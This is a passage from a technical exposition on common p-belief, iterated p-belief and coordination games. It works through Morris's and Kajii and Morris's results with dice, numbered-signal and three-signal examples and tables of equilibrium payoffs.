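The results are different when the information varies, whether or not p also varies. Kajii and Morris return to the example in which Ann and Bob observe numbers x₁ and x₂ that differ by at most ε. Let E be the event that both numbers lie between 0.3 and 0.6. By the calculation in the previous section, each application of B∗ᵖ moves both ends of the range inwards by ε(2p−1), as long as the range is at least 2ε wide. With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.75, the range shrinks to 0.35–0.55 and then to 0.4–0.5. It then vanishes, since a range of width 0.1 can cover at most half of the interval in which either person expects the other's number to lie.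 With ε = 0.001, each application moves each end by only 0.0005, but the range still vanishes after about 300 applications.

If ε is exactly 0, both people see the same number, and E is common p-belief for every p whenever it holds. Kajii and Morris prove the same contrast for every event that excludes some open interval of shared values. For any p above 1/2, such an event is never common p-belief when ε is positive but small enough. So very accurate information need not produce anything close to common knowledge, even though, for each fixed ε, CᵖE converges to C¹E as p approaches 1.

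### Common beliefs that are false

An event can be common p-belief at a state where it is false. Morris considers two people who have no information about a number drawn from 0, 1, 2, …, where 0 has a small probability δ. At every state, each assigns probability 1−δ to the event that the number is not 0. If p is at most 1−δ, this event is common p-belief at every state, including 0.

The common prior limits how often this can happen. Let G be the union of Ann's cells that contain a state of CᵖE. In each of these cells, she assigns probability at least p to both CᵖE and E. So CᵖE has at least a share p of G's probability, and the states in G where E is false have at most 1−p. Even if all of those states lie inside CᵖE, they account for at most (1−p)/p of its probability. For p = 0.9, E is false at most one-ninth of the time when it is common p-belief.

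At p = 1/2 the bound is 1, so it rules nothing out. Suppose an umpire draws a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. Ann learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}, and Bob learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4, 5}. Let E be the event {2, 3}. Ann gives E a probability of 1/2 in {1, 2} and 1/3 otherwise, and Bob gives it 1/2 in {1, 3} and 1/3 otherwise. They both 0.5-believe E only at 1. The event {1} is 0.5-evident, because Ann and Bob each give it a probability of 1/2 when the number is 1. So E is common 0.5-belief only when the number is 1, and E is then false.

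### Repeated common p-belief

In the last example, Ann and Bob each p-believe E and p-believe that both do, but neither of them thinks it possible that E is true and that both p-believe it. A variant of common p-belief rules this out. Tilman Börgers, and Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, studied it in papers of 1994. Börgers called it "common p-belief" and Fagin and Halpern "probabilistic common knowledge", but Monderer and Samet's later name, "repeated common p-belief", avoids confusion. At each level, people have to p-believe the conjunction of E and the level before:

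RᵖE = B∗ᵖE ∩ B∗ᵖ(E ∩ B∗ᵖE) ∩ B∗ᵖ(E ∩ B∗ᵖ(E ∩ B∗ᵖE)) ∩ …

Repeated common p-belief also has a fixed-point form. E is repeated common p-belief at ω exactly when some event F contains ω and everyone p-believes E ∩ F at every state in F, that is, F ⊆ B∗ᵖ(E ∩ F).

Anyone who p-believes "E and F" p-believes each of them. An event F of this kind is therefore p-evident and lies inside B∗ᵖE, which gives RᵖE ⊆ CᵖE. The reverse inclusion does not always hold at the same p. In the example with five numbers, B∗ᵖE is {1} at p = 1/2. E is false at 1, so E ∩ B∗ᵖE is empty. R^0.5 E is therefore empty, although C^0.5 E is not.

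A lower threshold closes the gap. Let F be CᵖE. Throughout F, everyone p-believes F and p-believes E. By the bound on combined beliefs, everyone gives "E and F" a probability of at least 1 − 2(1−p), which is 2p−1. So for p above 1/2,

RᵖE ⊆ CᵖE ⊆ R^(2p−1) E.

Morris attributes the second inclusion to a 1996 paper by Monderer and Samet. For instance, an event that is common 0.95-belief is repeated common 0.9-belief.

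No better general bound is possible. Suppose a cell of Ann's and a cell of Bob's each contain ten equally likely states, with nine states in common. E holds at eight of the nine shared states and at the one unshared state in each cell, and it is improbable in all other cells. At the shared states, each person assigns probability 0.9 to E and 0.9 to the set of shared states, so E is common 0.9-belief there. But each assigns only 0.8 to the set of shared states where E is true, which equals 2 × 0.9 − 1. E is also false at one of the nine states where it is common 0.9-belief, which is the largest share that the common prior allows.

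The two notions coincide for simple events. If E = E₁ ∩ E₂ is simple, the formula for simple events implies that Ann p-believes E only at states in E₁ and Bob only at states in E₂, so B∗ᵖE lies inside E. Every later level lies inside B∗ᵖE, so also requiring E at each level adds nothing. This also means that a simple event is never common p-belief when it is false. Oyama, who works only with simple events, can therefore describe CᵖE as the largest p-evident event inside E itself. The event that everyone takes part in a joint action is simple, so we can use either notion for questions about joint action.

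A single threshold p is not always enough to describe what people need. For such cases, *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) replaces the probability that everyone else takes part with a person's expected gain from joining, given who else joins. This gain must not fall when more people join, a condition that plays the role of monotonicity. Common **f**-belief in E is again the largest event inside E that is evident in the corresponding sense.

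## Iterated p-belief and how far it falls short

Common p-belief imposes a condition on everyone jointly at each level. Iterated p-belief instead takes separate chains, such as "Ann knows that Bob knows E", and replaces "knows" with "p-believes". Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) point out in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* that Aumann used chains of this kind when he described common knowledge in words.

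E is iterated p-belief for Ann at the states in

I₁ᵖE = B₁ᵖE ∩ B₁ᵖB₂ᵖE ∩ B₁ᵖB₂ᵖB₁ᵖE ∩ …

and for Bob at the states in

I₂ᵖE = B₂ᵖE ∩ B₂ᵖB₁ᵖE ∩ B₂ᵖB₁ᵖB₂ᵖE ∩ …

An event E is iterated p-belief when it is iterated p-belief for both people, so IᵖE = I₁ᵖE ∩ I₂ᵖE. Chains that name the same person twice in a row would add nothing, because people are certain of their own p-beliefs. Morris notes that Stinchcombe had defined the same notion in 1988 under another name.

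### Common p-belief implies iterated p-belief

If E is common p-belief at a state, it is also iterated p-belief there. We show by induction that each level Lₙ of common p-belief implies every chain with n operators. This is true of L₁, because if both p-believe E, then each does. Suppose it is true of Lₙ. Any chain with n + 1 operators that starts with Ann has the form "Ann p-believes G", where G is a chain with n operators. At a state in Lₙ₊₁, Ann p-believes Lₙ, and Lₙ implies G, so by monotonicity she p-believes G. The same holds for chains that start with Bob.

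The converse is true when p = 1. Suppose every chain holds at 1-belief. Ann then gives probability 1 to every chain that starts with Bob, because putting "Ann 1-believes that" in front of such a chain produces another chain. She also gives probability 1 to the chains that start with her. There are countably many chains, so she gives probability 1 to all of them holding at once. Bob does too, so I¹E is a 1-evident event on which both 1-believe E, and it therefore lies inside C¹E.

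When p is below 1, the step from "each" to "all together" fails. The die example shows this in six states. Ann's cells are {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, Bob's are {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}, and E is {1, 2, 3}. At p = 0.6 the chains are:

| Chain | States where it holds |
|---|---|
| Ann believes E | {1, 2, 3} |
| Bob believes E | {1, 3, 4} |
| Ann believes that Bob believes E | {3, 4} |
| Bob believes that Ann believes E | {1, 3, 4} |
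| Any longer chain starting with Ann | {3, 4} |
| Any longer chain starting with Bob | {1, 3, 4} |

Only state 3 is in all of them, so I^0.6 E = {3}, although C^0.6 E is empty.

When the result is 3, Bob cannot rule out 1 or 4. Ann believes E at 1 and 3, so he gives probability 2/3 to her believing it. At 3 and 4 she believes that he believes E, so he gives that probability 2/3 as well. But both are true only at 3, to which he gives probability 1/3. He believes each claim separately, as iterated belief requires, but common belief requires him to believe their conjunction, and he doesn't. When the result is 3, E is iterated p-belief for every p up to 2/3, but common p-belief only for p up to 1/2.

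### Mutually p-evident collections

Iterated p-belief also has a fixed-point form, but it needs a whole collection of events where common p-belief needs one. Morris calls a collection of events mutually p-evident if, for every event F in it, the events "Ann p-believes F" and "Bob p-believes F" are in it too. E is iterated p-belief at ω exactly when some mutually p-evident collection meets two conditions:

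1. It contains B₁ᵖE and B₂ᵖE.
2. Every event in it holds at ω.

If such a collection exists, it contains B₁ᵖE and B₂ᵖE, and applying a belief operator to any member gives another member, so it contains every chain. All the chains therefore hold at ω. Conversely, if all the chains hold at ω, they form such a collection. In the die example, the collection of chains has three members: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {3, 4}.

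The events that a p-evident event F implies also form a mutually p-evident collection. If F implies G, everyone p-believes G throughout F, so F also implies "Ann p-believes G" and "Bob p-believes G". This collection contains F, which implies all the other members. A mutually p-evident collection need not contain a p-evident event that implies all the others. The three events in the die example have only {3} in common, and {3} is not 0.6-evident. Morris describes the characterisation as "rather weak", and it saves little work, because we usually have to compute the chains to check it.

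It does limit the gap between the two notions when the state space is small. Suppose a collection of K events shows that E is iterated p-belief at ω, and let A be the event that all K of them hold. Throughout A, both people p-believe each of the K events. By the bound on combined beliefs, they therefore give A itself a probability of at least 1 − K(1−p). So A is evident at that lower level, and since both people also p-believe E throughout A, E is common belief at that level. A space with n states has 2ⁿ events, so K is at most 2ⁿ, and

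IᵖE ⊆ C^(1−2ⁿ(1−p)) E.

For a fixed number of states, then, a high enough level of iterated belief guarantees any level of common belief short of certainty. That level can be very high. To guarantee common 0.9-belief with six states, the formula gives a level of 1 − 0.1/64, or about 0.998. The die example needs a lower level because its chains produce three different events, while the formula allows for 64.

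### Almost always iterated belief, never common belief

The bound gets weaker as the number of states grows, and without a limit on that number, no bound of this kind exists. Morris proved that for any r and p with 1/2 < r ≤ p < 1, and any ε above 0, Ann and Bob can have information such that some event is iterated p-belief with probability at least 1−ε but is not common r-belief at any state. For example, an event can be iterated 0.999-belief with probability at least 0.999 without being common 0.501-belief at any state.

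In Morris's construction, Ann and Bob each receive a numbered signal, and E is the event that Ann's signal is not 1. The probabilities depend on p, r and ε. If p and r are both 0.6, we can use the following:

- If Bob's signal is between 1 and 5, he is more than 80% sure that Ann has the same number.
- If Ann's signal is between 2 and 5, she is more than 80% sure that Bob's number is one lower than hers.
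- If Ann's signal is 6, she gives probability 1/2 to Bob's also being 6, and 1/10 to each of the numbers from 1 to 5.
- At higher numbers, except the very highest, each gives close to 1/2 to the other's having the same number. Ann gives the other 1/2 to Bob's being one lower, and Bob gives most of the remainder to Ann's being one higher.

Bob 0.6-believes E unless his signal is 1. Ann 0.6-believes that Bob 0.6-believes E unless her signal is 2. Bob 0.6-believes that Ann 0.6-believes that Bob 0.6-believes E unless his signal is 2. Each longer chain also fails at a single signal, until we reach one that fails only when Bob's signal is 5. With signal 6, Ann gives probability only 1/10 to Bob's signal being 5, so she 0.6-believes that this chain holds, and she does so with every other signal too. The next chain therefore holds at every state, as does every chain after it. Chains fail only at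 signals from 1 to 5, so E is iterated 0.6-belief whenever both signals are above 5.

Under common belief, a signal that fails at one step stays excluded at every later step. When the procedure reaches Ann's signal 6, she has to believe that Bob's signal is none of the numbers from 1 to 5, and she gives this a probability of only 1/2. As with the lottery tickets, she believes each claim but not all of them together, so her signal 6 drops out. Bob, with a 6, gives probability 5/11 to Ann's having a 6. That leaves at most 6/11 for the remaining signals, which is below 0.6, so his signal 6 drops out as well. Ann, with a 7, then gives probability 1/2 to Bob's having a 6, and the process removes one signal after another until none are left.

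The example is so large because E must almost always be iterated p-belief. For Ann and Bob to be as sure as they are at the low signals, each pair of low numbers must be about five times as probable as the next pair up. These factors multiply, and the high signals must still have more total probability than all the low ones. With ε = 0.1, the construction needs about 2.4 billion signals for each person.

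The common prior makes the separation harder to produce, since Morris could not choose Ann's and Bob's beliefs independently. The separation also requires r to be above 1/2, because for r below 1/2 an event that is iterated p-belief with probability close to 1 must also be common r-belief with probability close to 1.

For p = 0.999 and r = 0.501, the two results leave an enormous range for the smallest number of states that allows a gap. At least nine are needed. With eight states, since 2⁸ is 256, any event that is iterated 0.999-belief is at least common 0.744-belief. With nine, the guarantee falls to 0.488, which is below r. In Morris's construction with ε = 0.001, each person can receive about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ different signals. He gives this as the number of states, but a state is a pair of signals. He calls both bounds "very loose". They leave open whether a gap this wide could arise in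 a situation of ordinary size, though a smaller one can arise with six states, as in the die example.

Even a small gap between iterated p-belief and common p-belief matters in a proof. In *Common Learning*, Cripps, Ely and colleagues (2006) ask when two people who each learn the value of an unknown parameter from private signals will also come to have common belief in it. In outlining their proof for a simple case, they conclude that one person thinks it highly probable that the other thinks it highly probable that the first believes the truth. They point out that common belief does not follow, because iterated p-belief is strictly weaker, and that they need further steps even in the simple case.

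### Revising by best response

Iterated p-belief does describe exactly what happens when players keep adjusting to each other. Suppose Ann and Bob play the coordination game with confidence threshold q, and the payoffs are the same at every state. Each starts with an arbitrary strategy. Ann plays 1 on the event E₁ and Bob plays 1 on the event E₂, where each can always tell whether their own event holds. They then both revise, each choosing the best response to the other's last strategy. If we set aside cases where someone is exactly indifferent, Ann's best response to E₂ is to play 1 when she q-believes E₂, and Bob's best response to E₁ is to play 1 when he q-believes E₁. Repeating this gives:

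| Round | Ann plays 1 on | Bob plays 1 on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | E₁ | E₂ |
| 1 | B₁^q E₂ | B₂^q E₁ |
| 2 | B₁^q B₂^q E₁ | B₂^q B₁^q E₂ |
| 3 | B₁^q B₂^q B₁^q E₂ | B₂^q B₁^q B₂^q E₁ |

Ann's strategies run through her chains of belief about E₁ and E₂. No chain is missing, because she can always tell whether E₁ holds, so "Ann q-believes E₁" is the same event as E₁, and similarly for Bob and E₂. She therefore plays 1 in every round exactly where both events are iterated q-belief for her. The same is true of Bob, so both play 1 in every round exactly on

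I^q E₁ ∩ I^q E₂.

In the die example, let q = 0.6, the generals' threshold when a failed attack loses 1.5. Ann starts by attacking at {1, 2, 3} and Bob at {1, 3, 4}. After one revision, Ann attacks at {3, 4} and Bob keeps his strategy. Neither then wants to change. State 3 is the only state at which both attack from the start and never stop, and the only one at which both starting events are iterated 0.6-belief.

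Ann's revised strategy includes an attack at 4, where E is false. This does her no harm, because E was only her starting strategy and doesn't affect the payoffs. If attacking were instead a mistake for her whenever the result is above 3, whatever Bob does, her first revision would be {3} rather than {3, 4}. Bob would give {3} a probability of only 1/3, so he would stop attacking altogether, and she would stop in the next round. This is consistent with C^0.6 E being empty. The chains describe the adjustment when the starting events don't constrain later rounds, but when the payoffs keep excluding the same states, we have to carry the earlier conditions forward.

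Maor and Solan (2014), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, build this into a definition. They study players who do not know how patient their partner is, and whose required confidence, f, depends on their own patience. In their "iterated f-belief", each player starts with an event, such as being patient enough to cooperate. At each step, a player must still meet all the conditions from earlier steps, and must believe that the other player meets all of theirs together. If both players can always tell whether their own starting event holds, and f is always above zero, then both meet every condition in exactly the states where the two starting events are common f-belief. The name is therefore misleading, and Maor and Solan cite Morris's die example to show that their notion differs from his.

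To interpret the best-response process, Morris imagines people who play the game repeatedly, with the state drawn afresh each time. They keep a strategy long enough to learn how well it does against the other player's before revising it. Strictly, this would take infinitely many plays between revisions, but he expects similar behaviour as long as revisions are much rarer than plays. He concedes that the process is "not especially compelling", but says he chose it because it gives a precise connection with iterated belief. Other processes would lead to other kinds of chain. He concludes more broadly that adjustment over time typically depends on beliefs about beliefs, in a way that no single evident event captures.

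Revision can also undo coordination that was nearly complete. In another of his examples, the state is a number 0, 1, 2, …, and each number is slightly less probable than the one before. Ann learns which of {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains it, and Bob learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, … does. At first Ann plays 1 except at 0, and Bob plays 1 except at 0 and 1. If 0 and 1 are very improbable, both almost always play 1. Suppose q is above 1/2. When Ann learns that the number is 1 or 2, she thinks 1 a little more likely, so she assigns probability less than 1/2 to Bob playing 1, and she switches to 0. Bob then switches when he learns that the number is 2 or 3, then Ann when she learns that it is 3 or 4, and so on. At any given number somebody eventually stops playing 1, so the starting events are not iterated q-belief at any number.

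### Larger groups and an open question

With more than two people, Morris defines E as iterated p-belief if, for every finite sequence of people i, j, …, k, person i p-believes that j p-believes that … k p-believes E. The characterisation by mutually p-evident collections carries over, with everyone's belief operators in place of Ann's and Bob's. There are many more chains, however. Two people have only two alternating chains of each length, while three people have 48 chains of length five in which nobody's name appears twice in a row.

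Balanquit (2016), in *Common Belief Revisited*, proposes a version with fewer chains, arguing that people tend to think of "the others" as if they were one person. In this version, Ann p-believes E, p-believes that all the others p-believe E, p-believes that all the others p-believe that she p-believes E, and so on, and the same holds for everyone else. For two people, this is ordinary iterated p-belief. For three, Balanquit's version requires Ann to p-believe that Bob and Carol *both* p-believe E, while Morris's requires her to p-believe that Bob does and, separately, that Carol does. Morris's version also includes the chain "Ann p-believes that Bob p-believes that Carol p-believes E", which Balanquit's leaves out.

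The relation between iterated p-belief and weak common p-belief is only partly known. An event is weak common p-belief if it is common p-belief given people's information or some coarser version of it. Morris's number example shows that weak common p-belief does not imply iterated p-belief. For any p from 1/2 up to the probability of "the number is not 0", that event is not iterated p-belief in any state, but it would be common p-belief in every state if Ann and Bob ignored what they heard.

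Morris could not determine whether an implication holds in the other direction. He asked whether, for 1/2 < r ≤ p < 1, an event can be iterated p-belief at a state where it isn't weak common r-belief. Neither of his main examples is such a case. In the die example, Ann could ignore the difference between hearing "1 or 2" and hearing "3". At state 3, she would then be certain of E and assign probability 2/3 to Bob having heard {1, 3, 4}. Bob would assign probability 2/3 to E and 2/3 to Ann being in her new cell {1, 2, 3}. E would then be common 0.6-belief, so given Ann's actual information it is weak common 0.6-belief. In the construction with numbered signals, the prior probability of E is at least p, so E is weak common p-belief at every state. The question still appears to be open.

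The closest recent work, by Pawlowitsch and colleagues, replaces the chains of iterated p-belief with chains of a different kind. In their definition, a person (δ, ε)-knows A on an event B if B nearly matches some event that the person can always tell to hold or not, with a mismatch of at most δ times B's probability, and A is false on at most a share ε of B. If both people (δ, ε)-know A on the same B, it is (δ, ε)-common knowledge there. They prove that alternating chains and "everyone at once" give the same result for this notion, and remark that the same equivalence does not seem to be available for common p-belief or its weak form. The events in their chains shrink at every step, with Ann (δ, ε)-knowing A on the odd-numbered events and Bob on the even-numbered ones, and a continuity argument shows that both (δ, ε)-know A on the limit. The chains of iterated p-belief need not shrink, so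 the proof does not carry over to them and does not answer Morris's question.

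## The largest event on which a coordinated action is feasible

Most joint ventures can succeed only in some states, so Morris adds a condition for each person to the coordination game, E₁ for Ann and E₂ for Bob. Each can always tell whether their own condition holds. If E₁ fails, Ann does better by staying out (action 0) whatever Bob does. If it holds, her payoffs are those of the coordination game, so acting (action 1) is a best response exactly when she gives a probability of at least q to Bob acting. Bob's payoffs depend on E₂ in the same way. The venture is viable on the simple event E = E₁ ∩ E₂.

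The main theorem about this game has two halves:

1. There is an equilibrium in which Ann acts on B₁^q C^q E and Bob acts on B₂^q C^q E. Each of them acts exactly when they q-believe that E is common q-belief.
2. If a strategy of Ann's survives iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, she acts only inside B₁^q C^q E. Bob likewise acts only inside B₂^q C^q E.

Ann and Bob both q-believe that E is common q-belief exactly when E is common q-belief, since B∗^q C^q E = C^q E. So C^q E is the largest event on which they can act together.

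Monderer and Samet proved the first general results linking common p-belief to equilibrium. Morris states the theorem for this game and describes it as a version of results from *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (1995) by Shin, Rob and Morris.

### Why acting there is an equilibrium

We write C for C^q E, F₁ for the event B₁^q C, on which Ann acts, and F₂ for the event B₂^q C, on which Bob acts. We check that Ann's strategy is a best response in each of her cells. The argument for Bob is the same.

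If Ann's cell lies outside E₁, she stays out, which is her best choice whatever Bob does. This agrees with her strategy, because outside E₁ she assigns probability 0 to E, and therefore to C, which lies inside E.

If her cell lies in F₁, she gives C a probability of at least q. Since C is q-evident, Bob q-believes C whenever C holds, and therefore acts. She therefore believes with probability at least q that Bob acts, so acting is a best response for her.

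The remaining cells lie inside E₁ but outside F₁. There Ann gives C a probability below q, but Bob may also act at states outside C, so we must still show that she gives F₂ a probability below q. Suppose she gave F₂ a probability of at least q in one of these cells, D. Let G be the set of states in F₂ that are also in F₁ or D. At any state in G, Ann gives F₂ a probability of at least q and is certain that she is in F₁ or D, so she q-believes G. Bob q-believes C, which lies inside G, so he q-believes G too. G is therefore a q-evident event inside E, and since C is the largest such event, G lies inside C. But G contains every state in D at which Bob acts, so C does too. Ann would then give C a probability of at least q in D, which would put D inside F₁ and contradict our choice of D. Morris asserts this step in his proof without an argument.

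### Why they can act nowhere else

The first round of deletion removes every strategy in which a person acts outside their own condition, so Bob's remaining strategies have him act only within E₂. In any cell where Ann gives E₂ a probability below q, acting is then worse for her than staying out, whichever remaining strategy Bob uses. The second round therefore limits her to acting within E₁ ∩ B₁^q E₂, which equals B₁^q E by the formula for simple events. It likewise limits Bob to B₂^q E.

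Each further round of deletion adds one level of belief. Suppose that deletion has limited Ann to acting on B₁^q X and Bob to acting on B₂^q X, where X is E or one of the levels of common q-belief. In the next round, Ann can act only where she also q-believes B₂^q X. This leaves B₁^q X ∩ B₁^q B₂^q X, which equals B₁^q(B∗^q X) by the same formula. Under a surviving strategy, Ann therefore acts only where she q-believes every level L₁, L₂, L₃, … of common q-belief. These levels shrink to C^q E, so by continuity she q-believes C^q E wherever she acts.

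A shorter argument works for equilibria alone. Wherever both people act in an equilibrium, each is certain of their own action and assigns probability at least q to the other acting. The event that both act is therefore q-evident. Since it lies inside E, it also lies inside C^q E. The longer argument is still useful because it does not require people's expectations of each other to be correct, whereas equilibrium does.

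The result depends on the payoffs only through q and E, and it holds however people got their information. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) gives a similarly general result for attacks in which each player also chooses when to begin. It describes the equilibria in terms of a notion of common knowledge, however the players learn about the world and communicate.

### An example with three signals

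Ann and Bob each see a signal, which is bad, fair or good. The venture is viable if neither of them sees "bad". The joint probabilities, in percent, are:

| | Bob sees bad | Bob sees fair | Bob sees good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann sees bad | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Ann sees fair | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Ann sees good | 0 | 5 | 40 |

The venture is viable with probability 70%. Someone who sees "fair" assigns probability 1/6 to the other person having seen "bad", 2/3 to "fair" and 1/6 to "good". Someone who sees "good" assigns probability 1/9 to the other person having seen "fair" and 8/9 to "good", and so is certain that the venture is viable.

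If q is at most 5/6, E is q-evident, because a person who sees "fair" assigns probability 5/6 to the other not having seen "bad", and a person who sees "good" assigns it probability 1. So C^q E is all of E, and Ann and Bob can act together 70% of the time.

If q is above 5/6, a person who sees "fair" is no longer confident enough to act. This leaves the event that both see "good", which has probability 40%. Someone who sees "good" gives this event a probability of 8/9, so it is q-evident for q up to 8/9. Above 8/9, a person who sees "good" stays out too, so Ann and Bob can never act together. Suppose q is 0.9 and both see "good". Both know that the venture is viable, but each thinks there is a 1/9 chance that the other saw "fair" and will stay out in case their partner saw "bad".

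The generals' threshold is M/(M+1), so a threshold of 5/6 corresponds to a loss of M = 5 and a threshold of 8/9 to M = 8. The next table gives each general's average payoff in the largest equilibrium. For comparison, the last column gives the average payoff if both generals had committed in advance to attack on "fair" or "good".

| Loss M | Threshold q | Both attack | Payoff in equilibrium | Payoff if bound in advance |
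|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4/5 | 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 70% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 6/7 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 8/9 | 40% | 0 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 9/10 | never | 0 | 0.25 |

When M rises from 5 to 6, the equilibrium payoff falls by 0.35, although the extra loss accounts for only 0.05 of this. At M = 6, Ann expects 5/6 − 6/6 = −1/6 from attacking when she sees "fair", so she stays out. She avoids a small expected loss, but if Bob has seen "good", he attacks alone and loses 6 instead of gaining 1.

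Morris and Shin stress that this kind of failure occurs only when the generals decide after receiving their information and have different interests. If they could commit to a plan beforehand, they would get the payoffs in the last column. If they shared every loss, so that a general who stayed behind while the other attacked alone also lost M, the threshold would be M/(2M+1). This is always below 1/2, so Ann and Bob could attack together on the full 70% however large M was.

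### Why iterated belief gives the wrong event

Common q-belief implies iterated q-belief, so if we used iterated belief to find the events on which people can act together, we could only err by including events on which they can't. The two notions give the same events in the three-signal example, but they differ almost completely in a game Morris describes.

In this game, each person gets 9 if both act, loses 10 by acting alone, and gets 0 by staying out, so the threshold is q = 10/19, or about 0.526. The two people receive the numbered signals from the earlier construction, and E is the event that Ann's signal is not 1. Acting is a mistake for Ann when her signal is 1, and otherwise both have the payoffs above. If signals 1 to 20 are the "low" ones, we can choose the remaining probabilities so that E is iterated 0.9-belief almost all the time.

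Deletion rules out acting at the signals in the same order as the computation of common belief removed them there, so both stay out at every low signal. If Ann's signal is 21, she gives probability 1/2 to Bob's being low, and so at most 1/2 to his acting, which is below the 10/19 she needs. If Bob's signal is 21, he gives probability 20/41 to Ann's being 21, and so at most 21/41 to her acting. His expected payoff from acting is then at most (9 × 21 − 10 × 20)/41 = −11/41. The remaining signals drop out in the same way, and the only strategy that survives for each of them is never to act.

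At signal 21, Ann still 0.9-believes every chain, because each chain fails at no more than one low signal and she assigns each low signal a probability of only 1/40. But to act, she needs to be confident that Bob's signal is not any of the twenty low signals.

Stronger iterated belief would not lead Ann and Bob to act. With 200 low signals, they can have iterated 0.99-belief in E almost all the time, and deletion still leaves neither of them acting. If Ann acted on every signal except 1 and Bob always acted, each would have an average payoff close to 9.

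### More people, more actions and unequal thresholds

People may need different levels of confidence. In the three-signal example, suppose that Ann loses 4 from a failed attack and Bob loses 6, so that their thresholds are 4/5 and 6/7. Bob stays out when he sees "fair", because 5/6 is below his threshold of 6/7. Ann would attack on "fair" if Bob did too, but he attacks only on "good". When she sees "fair", she thinks there is only a 1/6 chance that he saw "good", so she also stays out. They can attack together only when both see "good", just as they would if both had Bob's threshold.

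When people have different thresholds, we compute common belief using each person's own threshold pᵢ at every level, and we write **p** for the list of thresholds. The definitions of **p**-evident events and C^**p** E are otherwise unchanged.

When people have more than two actions, we need to know how much confidence a given action requires. Shin, Rob and Morris introduced p-dominance for this purpose, along with belief potential, a measure of how far doubt can spread through a group. *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1995) allows each person i a different threshold, pᵢ. A profile, a list of one action per person, is **p**-dominant if each person's action is a best response whenever they assign probability at least pᵢ to all the others playing their parts. Every pure-strategy equilibrium is **p**-dominant when all thresholds equal 1, so the lowest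 possible thresholds are the informative ones.

For example, suppose several friends each choose one of three cafés without talking to each other, and enjoy the evening only if they all choose the same one. One friend values meeting at the first café at 6, the second at 3 and the third at 2. In the worst case for choosing the first café, the others all go to the second whenever they don't all go to the first. The first is then a best response if the probability x that the others all go there satisfies 6x ≥ 3(1−x), so this friend's threshold for it is 1/3. The threshold is 6/(6+3) = 2/3 for the second café and 6/(6+2) = 3/4 for the third. A friend with different tastes has different thresholds.

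The first half of the theorem carries over to these games. Let S be the event that everyone's payoffs are those of the game in question and that each person knows their own. If a profile is **p**-dominant and F is a **p**-evident event inside S, then some equilibrium has everyone playing their part in the profile throughout F. Kajii and Morris (1997) prove this in *Refinements and Higher Order Beliefs* by first requiring each person i to play their part wherever they give F a probability of at least pᵢ. The game with this requirement has an equilibrium, in which everyone the requirement leaves free chooses a best response. Anyone bound by it gives a probability of at least pᵢ to F, where all the others play their parts, so playing their own part is also a best response. The equilibrium is therefore still an equilibrium without the requirement. Kajii and Morris call this result "the basic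 Lemma" and say that much of the literature on higher-order beliefs builds on it. The largest event to which it applies is C^**p** S.

The lemma allows people to play the profile outside F as well. In the three-signal example, when q is 0.15, the event that both people see "good" is q-evident, but acting only on "good" is not an equilibrium. Someone who sees "fair" assigns probability 1/6 to the other having seen "good", which is above 0.15, so they would act too.

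The second half of the theorem does not carry over as neatly, because with three or more actions the level of confidence that always justifies an action can differ from the level the action always requires. In an example from Kajii and Morris's 1995 paper, two players each choose H, T or X. If both choose X, each gets 1, and if only one does, both get 0. If neither does, one player gets 12 and the other 10, and who gets 12 depends on whether their choices match.

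Suppose a player assigns probability x to the other choosing X. In the worst case for X, the player is sure which of H and T the other would choose instead, and can get 12 whenever the other does not choose X. X is then a best response if x ≥ 12(1−x), or x ≥ 12/13. In the best case for X, the other is equally likely to choose H or T, so H and T each give 11 on average when the other does not choose X. Even then, X is a best response only if x is at least 11/12.

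Suppose also that outside some simple event E at least one player finds X a mistake. By the lemma, some equilibrium has both players choosing X wherever E is common 12/13-belief. By the short argument for equilibria, no equilibrium has both choosing X where E is not common 11/12-belief. Where E is common 11/12-belief but not common 12/13-belief, whether both can choose X in equilibrium depends on what each expects the other to do instead of X.

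The gap can be much wider in larger groups. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol can each join a venture in which a participant gains 1 if at least one other person joins and loses 4 otherwise. Ann should join if she thinks the probability that both others will join is at least 4/5, since the worst alternative is that neither does. But she should also join if she is certain that exactly one of them will, even though the probability that both join is then 0. A threshold on the probability that all the others join therefore misses some cases in which she should join. In *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Oyama (2023) handles such cases using each person's gain from acting, given who else acts, as common **f**-belief does. If the venture pays only when everybody joins, one threshold per person is enough, and both halves of the theorem hold for a group of any size.

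### What people can do and what they will do

The theorem describes what is feasible, meaning that both people act in some equilibrium. It does not guarantee that they will act. Never acting is also an equilibrium, whatever information they have, because each stays out if they expect the other to. In the three-signal example with q = 0.8, there are exactly three equilibria in which nobody randomises: Ann and Bob act on "fair" and "good", only on "good", or never. All three survive iterated deletion.

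A firm prediction requires some state in which a person would act regardless of what the other does. Suppose that anyone who sees "good" gains from acting whatever the other person does. Then never acting is no longer an equilibrium. Someone who sees "fair" believes there is a 1/6 chance that the other saw "good", so if q is below 1/6, they have to act too. If q is between 1/6 and 5/6, they may act or stay out, depending on what they expect another person who sees "fair" to do. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) studies this kind of question for a large population whose members choose whether to invest. It uses belief operators to examine which beliefs leave a person with only one reasonable action, even when other people still have two.

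One reason to expect people to act on the largest event is that doing so may give them the highest payoff. With the generals' original payoffs, staying out always gives 0, and the payoff from attacking rises the more often the other general attacks. The other general attacks at least as often in the largest equilibrium as in any other, so neither general does worse in that equilibrium after any signal. With q = 0.8, the three equilibria give each general payoffs of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.

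This reason depends on the payoffs. If the generals share every loss, attacking on "fair" and "good" is an equilibrium for every M, but each general's average payoff is 0.70 − 0.10M. When M is 8, this is −0.10, and both would be better off if nobody ever attacked. Each attacks only because the other is likely to, and a general who stays back while the other attacks loses as much as one who attacks alone.

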